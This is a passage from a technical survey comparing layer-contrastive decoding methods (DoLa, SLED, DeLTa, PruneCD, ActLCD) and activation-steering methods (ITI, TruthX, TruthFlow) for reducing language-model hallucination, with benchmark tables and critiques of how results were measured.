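DoLa searches for the earlier layer in only part of the model. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four consecutive ranges, called buckets, and used validation data to choose one bucket for each task. To save computation, they considered only the even-numbered layers within a bucket. For TruthfulQA and FACTOR, they split each benchmark in two and used each half to choose the bucket for the other. For GSM8K and for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, they chose the bucket using a tenth of GSM8K's training problems.

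| Model | Layers | Buckets | Chosen for TruthfulQA | Chosen for FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 2 | 16–31 | 0–15 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 2 | 20–39 | 0–19 |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | 3 | 40–59 | 0–19 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 | 4 | 60–79 | 0–19 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 4 | 24–31 | 2–7 |

DoLa leaves out layer 0 for MosaicML's MPT-7B because that model uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output head. A reading at layer 0 would mostly return the token just processed.

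Every model uses the highest bucket for TruthfulQA and the lowest for everything else. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference between TruthfulQA and FACTOR to answer length. TruthfulQA's answers are short, and a few factual words decide whether they are true. FACTOR's are whole sentences, with many words that carry no fact and do not need a contrast with the upper layers. For the reasoning tasks, they suggest that lower layers make better amateurs because those layers lack reasoning ability.

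The arithmetic fits the first explanation. Suppose a function word has a probability of 0.9 at both layer 20 and the final layer, while an awkward alternative has 0.1 at both. Subtracting layer 20 gives both words a score of zero, which removes the final layer's preference for the natural wording. In a long sentence, this can happen at many tokens, and the effect adds up. Subtracting an early layer that does not yet favor either word keeps most of that preference.

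But most later models do not follow this pattern. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, repeated the bucket selection on the four LLaMA models and six others. The LLaMA models gave the same result. Of the other six, only Phi-2 used upper layers for TruthfulQA and lower ones for FACTOR. Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B used the lower bucket for both benchmarks, and Gemma-7B used the upper bucket for both. If answer length determined the best bucket, the choice should not vary so much between models tested on the same answers.

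This matters to anyone applying DoLa to a new model, because Hugging Face's advice on settings follows the 2023 results. Hugging Face offers two presets, "low" and "high", and recommends low for long reasoning answers and high for short ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, choosing by validation would have led to the opposite preset from the recommended one.

### How much the choice of layer matters

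The simplest alternative is to subtract the same layer at every token. Chuang and colleagues call this DoLa-static and argue against it because the best layer depends too much on the data. For LLaMA-7B, layer 10 worked best on one random tenth of GSM8K's training problems, and layer 2 worked best on another. Using layer 10 on the second set lowered the score, whereas DoLa with the lower bucket came close to the best fixed layer on both sets. Finding a good fixed layer also takes 16 to 40 validation runs, while choosing a bucket takes two to four.

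Their full results are more favorable to a fixed layer. With the layer chosen on validation data, DoLa-static beat DoLa in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR, usually by about a point. DoLa beat DoLa-static in seven of eight comparisons on StrategyQA and GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the fixed layer was clearly better for the two smaller models, as the MC3 scores below show. The table also includes a version that always subtracts layer 0.

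| Model | No contrast | Layer 0 only | Fixed layer from validation | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 19.2 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.8 | 30.2 | 38.4 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.2 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 22.7 | 31.2 | 35.7 | 34.3 |

The results for layer 0 are hard to reconcile with the explanation of why DoLa works. Layer 0 holds only the embedding of the latest token. After "The capital of Washington State is", its prediction depends only on "is", so it cannot contain a plausible but less factual guess about the capital. Subtracting it still produced 67% to 84% of DoLa's gain on MC3. Most of the improvement on this test therefore does not require an amateur that makes factual errors.

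Part of the gain may come from how Chuang and colleagues scored the answers. They left out the softmax in step 5 only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, because the results were better without it. For LLaMA-7B, MC2 was 40.6 with no contrast, 52.2 with DoLa and the softmax, and 63.8 with DoLa and no softmax. Without the softmax, each token's score is the raw difference between two log-probabilities. When that difference is positive, as it was for Olympia, an extra token raises the answer's total. Long answers can then get a bonus instead of the usual penalty, which would help on any question where the true answers are longer than the false ones.

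The maximum-divergence rule also seems to vary its choice of layer less than its description suggests. Sakai and colleagues found that for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, it picked layer 16, the lowest in the upper bucket, more than 80% of the time. *PruneCD* found that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it consistently picked layer 16 from the upper half and layer 0 from the lower half. Predictions generally get closer to the final layer's with depth, so the layer with the largest divergence tends to be the lowest in its range. DoLa therefore often subtracts the same layer, which is not always a good choice. For LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, validation selected layer 30 as the best fixed layer, near the opposite end of the bucket from layer 16.

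A large divergence can also mean that the early layer's distribution is nearly uniform. *PruneCD* measured the entropy of the readings, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across tokens. Over 1,000 TriviaQA questions, entropy averaged 1.37 for the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.75 for the early readings DoLa used, close to the 11.76 of a perfectly uniform distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Subtracting a uniform distribution changes every token's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking or affect greedy decoding.

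The best evidence that the choice of layer matters at all comes from a test on FACTOR in which Chuang and colleagues replaced the divergence rule with a random choice. For LLaMA-7B, random selection still beat ordinary decoding, by about one point on Wikipedia passages and two on news. For the three larger models, it did worse than ordinary decoding. The biggest drop was for LLaMA-13B, from 62.6% to 54.8% on Wikipedia, where DoLa scored 66.2%. A fixed layer did at least as well as DoLa on most of the same tests, so these results do not show that each token needs its own layer. Random selection may have done worse only because changing the layer arbitrarily from one token to the next makes the scores of different sentences hard to compare.

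### Autocontrastive decoding and small models

A few months before DoLa, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) introduced autocontrastive decoding in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, a method that also subtracts one layer of a model from another. Like the original contrastive decoding, it was meant to make text less repetitive and more coherent. They tested it on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, and on the smaller GPT-Neo-125M.

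Gera and colleagues froze the model and trained a new output head for every second layer on ordinary web text, instead of reusing the model's own head for the earlier readings. In GPT-2 Medium, they always subtracted layer 12 from layer 24, with the usual plausibility threshold of 0.1. Tokens below the threshold keep their original probabilities. If the tokens that pass have a combined probability of 0.9, the method divides that 0.9 among them according to their contrastive scores. The result is a complete probability distribution, which researchers can use for any kind of sampling or scoring.

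With greedy decoding on Wikipedia passages, the method raised a measure of variety in the text's word sequences from 0.21 to 0.75 and slightly improved coherence with the prompt. Human raters judged its output a little better than that of GPT-2 XL, a model four times the size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its broader context, accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, above GPT-2 XL's 51%.

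However, Gera and colleagues noticed that the method could also increase hallucination. They report this only anecdotally, without measurements, but one of their samples illustrates it. The prompt concerns the first ironclad warships with all-steel armor and names the Italian *Caio Duilio*, launched in 1876. With greedy decoding, the model invented a German ship and then began repeating the prompt. With the contrast, it did not repeat itself, but it dated the Italian ship to 1230 and invented a second ship from 1252. Preventing repetition makes a model generate more new claims, and a model with little factual knowledge will get many of them wrong.

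Chuang and colleagues applied DoLa to GPT-2 Medium and found no gain on any measure. MC1 and MC2 each fell by about half a point, and MC3 fell from 20.0 to 16.4. On FACTOR, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They suggest that a small model stores too few facts for its layers to differ much in factual knowledge, so contrasting them amplifies nothing useful.

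That is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it, because GPT-2 is also older than LLaMA and had different training data. Too few stored facts would explain why DoLa brings no improvement, but not why the model scores below chance. A model with little to contrast should score about the same as before, so the subtraction must have favored the false sentences. Chuang and colleagues also did not test Gera and colleagues' trained output heads on a large model, which would have shown whether autocontrastive decoding becomes more factual with scale.

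## Other ways to use a model's layers at decoding time

DoLa ranks tokens only by how much their probability changed between two layers. One of these is an early layer, whose predicted distribution can be almost uniform. DoLa picks that layer by how far its distribution diverges from the final layer's, and it applies the contrast at every token. Later methods each change one of these choices. None retrains the language model, but two need labelled answers before they can run.

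### Keeping the final layer's preference

Self Logits Evolution Decoding, the method that Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, introduced, keeps the final layer's logits and adjusts them by a limited amount:

new logit_i = logit_i − (α/τ)(p_i − m_i)

Here p_i is the final layer's probability for token i, and m_i is an estimate of what that probability should be. The step size is α, and τ is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax and is normally 1. A token's logit rises if m_i is larger than p_i and falls if m_i is smaller. The update is one step of gradient descent on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between m and p, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

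The estimate m comes from comparing the final layer with every earlier one. Training fits the final logits to real text, so Zhang, Juan and colleagues assume that the change from an earlier layer to the last one points roughly towards the truth. If token i were the right answer, a training step at layer n would raise its logit and lower the others in proportion to their probabilities. SLED measures how closely the actual change resembles this ideal one:

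1. For each earlier layer n and candidate token i, compute the cosine similarity between logits_final − logits_n and e_i − p_n. Here p_n holds layer n's probabilities, and e_i gives token i a probability of 1 and every other token 0.
2. Replace negative similarities with 0 and square the rest.
3. Add up each token's values across layers, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. These are the m_i.

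To save computation, SLED does this only for the k most likely tokens and gives all others a logit of about −1,000.

In the DoLa example, Olympia rose from 0.1 at layer 16 to 0.4 at the final layer, while Seattle stayed at 0.5. If SLED uses only layer 16 as its earlier layer, the similarity is 0.83 for Olympia, 0.33 for Seattle and negative for the third token, which gives m = 0.87 for Olympia and 0.13 for Seattle. With α = 1, Olympia's probability becomes 0.59 and Seattle's 0.32. With α = 0.1, Seattle remains more likely. Since p_i and m_i both lie between 0 and 1, no logit can move by more than α/τ. At α = 1 and τ = 1, SLED therefore can't reverse the order of two tokens if one is more than about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

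SLED averages estimates based on how the logits change after each layer, so a token can receive a high m_i even if no early layer ranked it first. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) simplifies this by describing SLED as a weighted average of every layer's predictions.

Zhang, Juan and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral families. These are the results for two Llama 2 chat models:

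| Model | Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Greedy | 35.6 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 38.7 |
| 7B | DoLa | 33.4 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| 7B | SLED | 37.1 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 55.7 |
| 70B | Greedy | 36.0 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 31.3 |
| 70B | DoLa | 31.6 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| 70B | SLED | 38.3 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 47.7 |

The comparison puts DoLa at a disadvantage because DoLa had to choose from all the earlier layers at once. Zhang, Juan and colleagues observe that it performs worse with this full range than with a smaller one. When they gave both methods the same limited set of layers, SLED's lead shrank. On TriviaQA, the 7B chat model scored 44.4% with greedy decoding, 45.2% with DoLa and 47.6% with SLED, and the 13B model scored 63.0%, 63.2% and 63.3%.

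SLED's gains on FACTOR seem to come mostly from its cut-off at k tokens, and may have little to do with the gradient step. On a subset of the benchmark, the Llama 2 7B base model scored 52% with greedy decoding and 68% with SLED's best settings. It still scored 66.5% with α = 0.01 and k = 20, although a step that small barely moves the logits. The 7B chat model scored 72.5% with α = 0.01, and no larger step did better. FACTOR scores fixed sentences, and each token outside the top k lowers a sentence's total enormously, so the sentence with the fewest such tokens tends to score highest.

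Like the plausibility threshold, the cut-off alone does not change the output of greedy decoding, so the gains in True\*Info must come from the step itself. Keeping the final logits also matters. When Zhang, Juan and colleagues used m alone as the 7B chat model's prediction, MC1 fell to 25.2, about ten points below greedy decoding.

SLED needs no training, though its developers used about 5% of each dataset to choose settings. Rashtchian and Juan later reported accuracy gains of up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two datasets, in tests that included Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS.

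### Fitting a line through the logits

DoLa compares two layers, so an irregularity in either one affects the result. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, use several layers near the top of the model instead. For each token, they fit a straight line by least squares to its logits from layer M to the final layer N, then read the line at a chosen depth L:

predicted logit_i = a_i + b_i × L

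The slope b_i shows how quickly the token's logit is rising. DeLTa then applies softmax to the tokens that pass the usual plausibility threshold of 0.1. Suppose Olympia's logits at layers 30, 31 and 32 are 11, 12 and 13, while Seattle's stay at 13.2. Seattle has the higher logit at the last layer, 32. Extending the lines to an imaginary layer 32.5 gives Olympia 13.5 and Seattle 13.2, so Olympia overtakes it.

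The idea has precedents. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, had already extrapolated the probabilities of critical tokens beyond the last layer. They also used entropy to choose the lower layer for the contrast, so that the choice did not depend on the final layer. And if DeLTa fits its line to only the last two layers, its prediction is:

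logit_N + (L − N)(logit_N − logit_(N−1))

O'Brien and Lewis used this formula for two separate models. Here, the second-to-last layer is the amateur and L − N is the contrast strength.

In practice, DeLTa rarely extrapolates. For three models on five tasks, He and colleagues used validation data to choose M and L, and the best L was the final layer in 13 of the 15 cases. The line then only smooths the final logits using those of the layers just below. In five of the 13 cases, the line was fitted to only two points, so it passed exactly through the final logits and changed nothing. DeLTa scored the same in all five as a baseline that applies only the plausibility threshold.

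That baseline is the fairest comparison. He and colleagues did not test greedy decoding. Their ordinary baseline samples at a temperature of 0.9, and it lacks the repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used, that they applied to every other method. The DoLa column gives the better of its two layer ranges:

| Task | Model | Ordinary sampling | Threshold only | DoLa | DeLTa |
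|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| StrategyQA | Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| StrategyQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 72.1 |

On TriviaQA, DeLTa's regression gives no improvement over the threshold alone. On StrategyQA it adds three to six points, but L was set to the final layer for all three models, so the regression did not extrapolate. Smoothing seems to help with reasoning, and there is little evidence that extrapolating past the final layer recovers facts. On True\*Info, DeLTa beat DoLa by 0.4 to 4.1 points, but with Mistral it scored 47.0, below the 53.8 of ordinary sampling.

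### Removing layers instead of stopping early

PruneCD addresses the flatness of early readings. An early exit skips every layer above the chosen one, including the top layers that turn a rough prediction into a confident one. PruneCD instead makes its amateur by removing a few layers from the middle of the model and running the rest. The input to a removed layer passes unchanged to the next remaining layer, which is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

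The resulting predictions are much closer to the full model's than those from early exit. On TriviaQA questions, their entropy averaged 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model. On average, 15.5 of the pruned model's 25 most likely tokens were also among the full model's top 25, whereas early exit averaged 0.43.

Before anyone uses the method, a one-time search decides which layers to remove:

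1. Find the half of the layers whose removal does least damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text. This leaves out layers that the model needs for fluent language.
2. Remove each of these layers in turn and measure MC1 on TruthfulQA questions.
3. Select the few layers whose individual removal lowers MC1 most.

Testing every combination would take far more work, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four of 32 layers. The shortcut ignores how layers interact, so the selected group may not be the one that lowers MC1 most. In one example for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search selected layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. PruneCD then computes log p_full − λ log p_pruned for each token above the threshold, where λ sets the strength of the contrast.

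Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Decoding | MC1 | True\*Info | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 38.6 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| DoLa | 38.7 | 52.6 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| PruneCD | 42.8 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 81.4 |

The increase in True\*Info is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects a change in how the model declines to answer. The share of truthful answers rose only from 88.9% to 92.8%, while the share of informative ones doubled from 42.0% to 85.2%. According to *PruneCD*, the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then gave a reason, and the automated judges counted such answers as both truthful and informative. The reason can still be useful to a reader.

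The search in step 2 also requires labelled true and false answers. The reported MC1 scores cover all 790 questions in the version of TruthfulQA used, so the test seems to include the questions that guided the search. The other columns are more reliable evidence that the method works, and they show a clear gain in mathematics and almost none in recall. Those gains do not depend on tuning λ for each task. With λ fixed at 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 67.5% on TriviaQA and 81.4% on GSM8K.

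### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues leave DoLa's subtraction alone and change only how it selects the premature layer. At each layer, they average the attention weights of all the heads at the current position. This gives a distribution over the tokens so far, showing which ones the layer is drawing on. They then test three rules for choosing a layer from the candidate range:

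- the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, by Jensen-Shannon divergence
- the layer with the highest attention entropy, whose attention is most spread out
- the layer with the lowest attention entropy, whose attention is most concentrated

They tested ten models, using only multiple-choice benchmarks. The lowest-entropy rule had the clearest effect, but mainly on older models. Each cell gives the TruthfulQA score with ordinary decoding, with DoLa and with the lowest-entropy rule, in that order:

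| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 / 34.6 / 33.4 | 40.4 / 56.5 / 62.8 | 20.6 / 30.5 / 36.5 |
| Phi-2 | 28.5 / 33.4 / 29.3 | 42.8 / 55.5 / 59.5 | 21.9 / 30.3 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 / 35.1 / 35.0 | 48.0 / 56.3 / 56.3 | 25.6 / 29.9 / 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 / 35.6 / 35.5 | 49.1 / 57.4 / 57.4 | 26.3 / 30.6 / 30.5 |

For LLaMA-7B, the rule chose layers from 22 to 30, whereas DoLa mostly chose layer 16. Sakai and colleagues suggest that MC2 and MC3 were higher because the rule adapts to each token. But Chuang and colleagues had reported an MC3 of 40.0 for the same model when they subtracted layer 30 at every token, so the rule may help simply because it selects deeper layers.

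For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all three attention rules score within 0.2 points of DoLa on every measure. Nearly uniform early readings would explain this, since subtracting one flat distribution has almost the same effect as subtracting another. They could also explain why the scores are still well above those of ordinary decoding. If the scoring leaves out the final softmax, as DoLa's does on TruthfulQA, subtracting even a flat distribution gives longer answers a bonus.

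On FACTOR's news subset, the lowest-entropy rule scored higher than DoLa with LLaMA-33B (65.5% against 63.5%) but lower with Gemma-7B (72.7% against 74.8%). The rule needs no training but, like DoLa, uses validation data to choose the range of candidate layers.

### Learning when to contrast

Contrasting layers at every token also alters predictions that were already right. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ActLCD, which trains a small network, or policy, to choose at each token between DoLa's contrast and the final layer's ordinary prediction. The policy chooses based on the model's intermediate vectors and logits.

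Training starts with answers the language model has already written. GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference answer and marks the false parts. A program then converts these marks into a label for each token showing whether the contrast was needed. The policy first learns to imitate these labels. Reinforcement learning then estimates the total reward that each decision leads to over the rest of the answer, considering only decisions that received enough probability in the imitation stage.

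| | Contrast needed | Contrast not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy applies it | +1 | −1 |
| Policy does not apply it | −5 | +2 |

If later rewards are ignored, these reward values make applying the contrast the better choice whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds one in three. With them, the policy identified 90.6% of the cases that needed a contrast, up from 61.0% with the default rewards. However, the policy learns from recorded text, so its training doesn't include what the model would have written after a different decision.

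Results for the five general-purpose models, as True\*Info and accuracy on StrategyQA and GSM8K, were:

| Model | True\*Info: greedy / DoLa / ActLCD | StrategyQA: greedy / DoLa / ActLCD | GSM8K: greedy / DoLa / ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 40.8 / 44.7 | 67.8 / 69.2 / 75.3 | 56.0 / 56.2 / 63.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 / 48.4 / 57.4 | 69.6 / 67.4 / 72.6 | 60.1 / 57.0 / 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.9 / 51.8 / 57.7 | 73.5 / 71.0 / 73.8 | 53.2 / 51.1 / 59.0 |
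| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 / 41.8 / 43.4 | 74.8 / 73.5 / 77.3 | 82.1 / 81.2 / 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 / 44.7 / 50.5 | 69.7 / 70.6 / 76.5 | 70.4 / 66.2 / 70.8 |

ActLCD beats both alternatives throughout, though sometimes by less than a point. A simpler rule, which applied the contrast only when the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, worked less well. With this rule, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4% to 66.9% on StrategyQA, below greedy decoding.

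SLED looks much less effective in the same experiments. Its True\*Info scores ranged from 1.3 points above those of greedy decoding to 14.2 points below. An implementation error is unlikely to explain these results, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues had consulted SLED's developers and closely reproduced the developers' Llama 2 results on StrategyQA and GSM8K. However, they chose SLED's settings on GSM8K, and other settings might have worked better on TruthfulQA.

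ActLCD also reduced how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. It lowered the rate in 17 of 18 comparisons with greedy decoding, across nine models and two programming languages. For Llama-3.1-8B in Python, the rate fell from 23.0% to 16.2%, though DoLa did nearly as well, at 16.8%.

These gains require giving up DoLa's main convenience, since ActLCD needs reference answers, a stronger model to annotate mistakes, and a trained policy. The annotation prompts cover TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K, the benchmarks in the table. If the policy was trained on questions like those in the tests, part of its advantage over DoLa may come from having learned each benchmark's typical errors.

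## Adding a truthful direction: how inference-time intervention works

Unlike contrastive decoding, activation steering changes the answering model's internal vectors, so every later layer works from the altered values. Most later work builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from Li and colleagues. ITI grew out of their finding that probes on certain attention heads reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the model's own answers were right only about 30% of the time. A probe that guessed, however, would be right about half the time.

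### From labelled answers to a vector

ITI needs some preparation before the model can answer anything:

1. Join each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, and label the pair true or false. This gives 5,918 pairs.
2. Run the model on every pair and record the output of each attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so each pair gives 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.
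3. For each head, train a probe on four fifths of the available pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the head's truthful direction, θ.
6. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.

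Then, at every token the model generates, ITI adds α × σ × θ to the output of each chosen head, where α is the steering strength. Leaving out some rescaling, the attention step of layer ℓ becomes:

u_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Σ_k Q_k (a_k + α σ_k θ_k)

The sum runs over the layer's heads. a_k is head k's normal output, and Q_k is the matrix that converts its 128 numbers into the 4,096 of the residual stream. The added term is zero for heads outside the chosen K. After trying a range of values on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15. They took the directions from one half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

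Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, averaging (0.9, 0.4) for true answers and (0.3, −0.4) for false ones. The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. If σ is 0.8, ITI adds 15 × 0.8 = 12 units in that direction, or (7.2, 9.6).

That is twelve times the distance between the two averages, and the real shifts are probably about as extreme. If a head's outputs are roughly bell-shaped for both kinds of answer, a probe accuracy of 83% means the averages are at most about 1.4σ apart, whereas ITI moves the output by 15σ. ITI therefore pushes the head far outside its normal range, rather than turning a typical "false" activation into a typical "true" one. The model presumably still works because ITI does not shift the other 976 heads.

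### Reading truth is easier than changing it

ITI uses probes to choose the heads but not to set the direction. This may seem odd, since a probe's weights already form a vector that separates true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA-7B:

| Direction added | True\*Info |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
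| Mean true minus mean false | 42.3 |

Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction without using truth labels. It requires only that a statement and its opposite receive probabilities that add up to about 1.

A random direction barely changes the score, so the improvement does not come just from disturbing the model. The directions in the last two rows come from the same labels and heads, but the mean difference improves the score almost three times as much as the probe weights do.

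For example, say a head's output has two features. Feature A is higher by 1 on average when the answer is true, and feature B has the same average either way. Their random variation is equal in size and has a correlation of 0.8. A good probe will use B to cancel out some of the noise in A, so its weights will be proportional to (1, −0.8). Those weights are the best way to read truth from the head, but adding them as a vector pushes B down almost as far as it pushes A up, even though the mean difference between true and false answers is (1, 0), with no difference in B.

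A probe's accuracy therefore shows that a head contains information about truth, but not that later layers use that information, or that moving the head's activations along the probe's weights will change what the model writes. This is also a reason to doubt step 4, which still ranks heads by probe accuracy, because a head with an accurate probe could have little influence on the answer.

Other work has also favored the mean difference. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that the mean difference identifies truth directions in sets of true and false statements better than other linear probes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) applies a mean-difference vector to a whole layer of Llama-3-8B to try to raise the probability of a correct answer after several false sentences.

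### Too little and too much

As the steering strength increases, True\*Info first rises and then falls. Weak steering changes few answers. Strong steering makes more of them truthful, but it also makes the model evasive and eventually degrades the text. The best strength depends on how much evasiveness a user will accept.

The trade-off also appeared when Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, later ran ITI on a different model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of truthful answers rose from 37.0% to 41.7%, while the share of informative ones fell from 86.3% to 77.7%. True\*Info rose only from 31.9 to 32.4. Of the 817 answers, 187 were uninformative replies such as "I have no comment".

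ITI's best-known result is much more impressive. ITI raised True\*Info from 32.5 to 65.1 on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Doubling the score without changing any weights was remarkable in 2023, and it did much to make steering a standard approach to hallucination. But Alpaca was an early model with a low starting score, and ITI's gains have been much smaller on the newer chat models discussed below.

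### Editing in a learned space

One direction per head may miss part of what distinguishes true answers. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) train several probes on each head and constrain them to be at right angles to each other, so that each captures a different signal. They also take activations from more positions in the text than ITI does. They report that the method raised the truthfulness of Llama-2-7B from 40.8% to 74.5%.

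In TruthX, Zhang, Yu and Feng argue that steering attention heads alone is too limited, because researchers generally regard the feed-forward modules of a transformer as its store of knowledge. They also want to change truthfulness without disturbing whatever else an activation represents. They therefore train an autoencoder, which compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, on the outputs of both the attention and feed-forward modules.

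The autoencoder has two encoders. One produces a "truthful" code and the other a "semantic" code, each of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder combines them to rebuild the original vector. The training data are activations from matched true and false answers, using only tokens that appear in both. If the question is "Are you a human?", the true answer "No, I'm an AI assistant" and the false answer "Yes, I'm Bob" share "I'm", so any difference between its two activations comes from the surrounding text. Training has three aims:

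- The decoder should reconstruct the original activation.
- Truthful codes should be close together for activations from true answers and far from those of false ones, while semantic codes should group the same token together whether the answer is true or false.
- If a matched pair swap their truthful codes, the decoder should turn each activation into the other.

The truthful direction δ is again a difference of means, but between truthful codes instead of raw activations. To edit an activation x, TruthX decodes it twice, once with δ added to its truthful code and once with δ subtracted. It then adds the difference, times the steering strength:

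new x = x + α × [decode(semantic, truthful + δ) − decode(semantic, truthful − δ)]

TruthX's decoder also receives the codes of the current activation, so the same δ produces a different edit for each token, whereas ITI always adds the same vector. TruthX applies its edits to the 10 of 64 modules where the truthful codes best separate true from false.

TruthX raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's True\*Info score from 31.9 to 65.5 and its MC1 score from 34.6 to 54.2. Across 13 models, the average True\*Info gain was about 20 points, ranging from 2 for ChatGLM3-6B to 34 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. TruthX also made Llama-2-7B-Chat slightly more informative, whereas ITI had made it less informative.

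The direction matters. A random δ gave an MC1 of 35.0, and a random one at right angles to the real δ gave 34.9, both almost the same as no steering. Reversing δ lowered MC1 to 15.5. The reversal is stronger evidence of a causal effect than ITI's ablation, because moving the same distance in opposite directions has opposite effects.

The direction TruthX finds may partly reflect the difference between sober and fanciful writing, rather than truth alone. The training data contrast true answers with common misconceptions, yet reversing δ makes the model write pure fantasy. When asked what animal it is, it answers that it is a dragon, and it writes that picking up a penny will take you to "a magical land of pennies and rainbows". With δ added, the answers tend to be long and careful. When asked whether learning music helps thinking, the steered model answers that there is some evidence for it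 but more research is needed.

A later test also found much smaller gains. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the released version of TruthX on Llama-2-7B-Chat. True\*Info rose from 44.6 to 49.5, while MC1 fell slightly, from 32.0 to 31.5. They used different prompts and had GPT-4 grade the answers, and their steering strength may have differed too. Even so, the drop from a 34-point gain to about 5 points shows that the result depends heavily on the test setup.

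### A separate correction for each question

A fixed strength may be too weak for one question and too strong for another. LITO, a 2024 extension of ITI, keeps the truthful directions but adjusts the strength. Wang and colleagues describe a method that generates an answer at each of several strengths, then uses a small recurrent network trained to choose between them. It can also decline to answer if the model's uncertainty seems too high. Suppose the model outputs "Seattle" without steering, "Olympia" with moderate steering and "I have no comment" with strong steering. LITO can return "Olympia", as long as its network selects the better answer. If the directions are wrong for a question, though, trying more strengths won't help.

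TruthFlow also predicts a new direction for each question. Wang and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect answers and measured the difference between their average activations at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they plotted these differences in two dimensions, many pointed roughly the same way as the overall average, but others did not. They conclude that no single vector can correct the answers to every question.

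The plot is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Each arrow comes from one pair of answers, which differ in wording and subject as well as in truth, so the arrows would scatter even if all the questions shared one truthful direction. Wang and colleagues accept that the individual differences are noisy, and part of their method is meant to remove the noise.

TruthFlow uses flow matching, a technique from image generation in which a network learns to move a point from one distribution to another. Let h be the model's vector at the last token of a question, and d the difference between the average activations of its correct and incorrect answers. The method then works as follows:

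1. During training, choose points on the straight line from h to d: z_t = (1 − t)h + td, with t between 0 and 1. Train the network to predict d − h from z_t and t.
2. For a new question, start at its h and follow the network's predictions in 16 small steps. The end point is an estimate of d, which the program could not calculate directly without knowing the answers.
3. Keep only the part of this estimate that lies along the 10 to 20 main directions found among the training questions' differences. This is meant to remove details specific to one question.
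4. Multiply the result by the steering strength and add it at one middle layer, for every token of the question and the answer.

Training takes a few seconds on 408 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The other 409 questions gave these True\*Info scores:

| Model | Greedy | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
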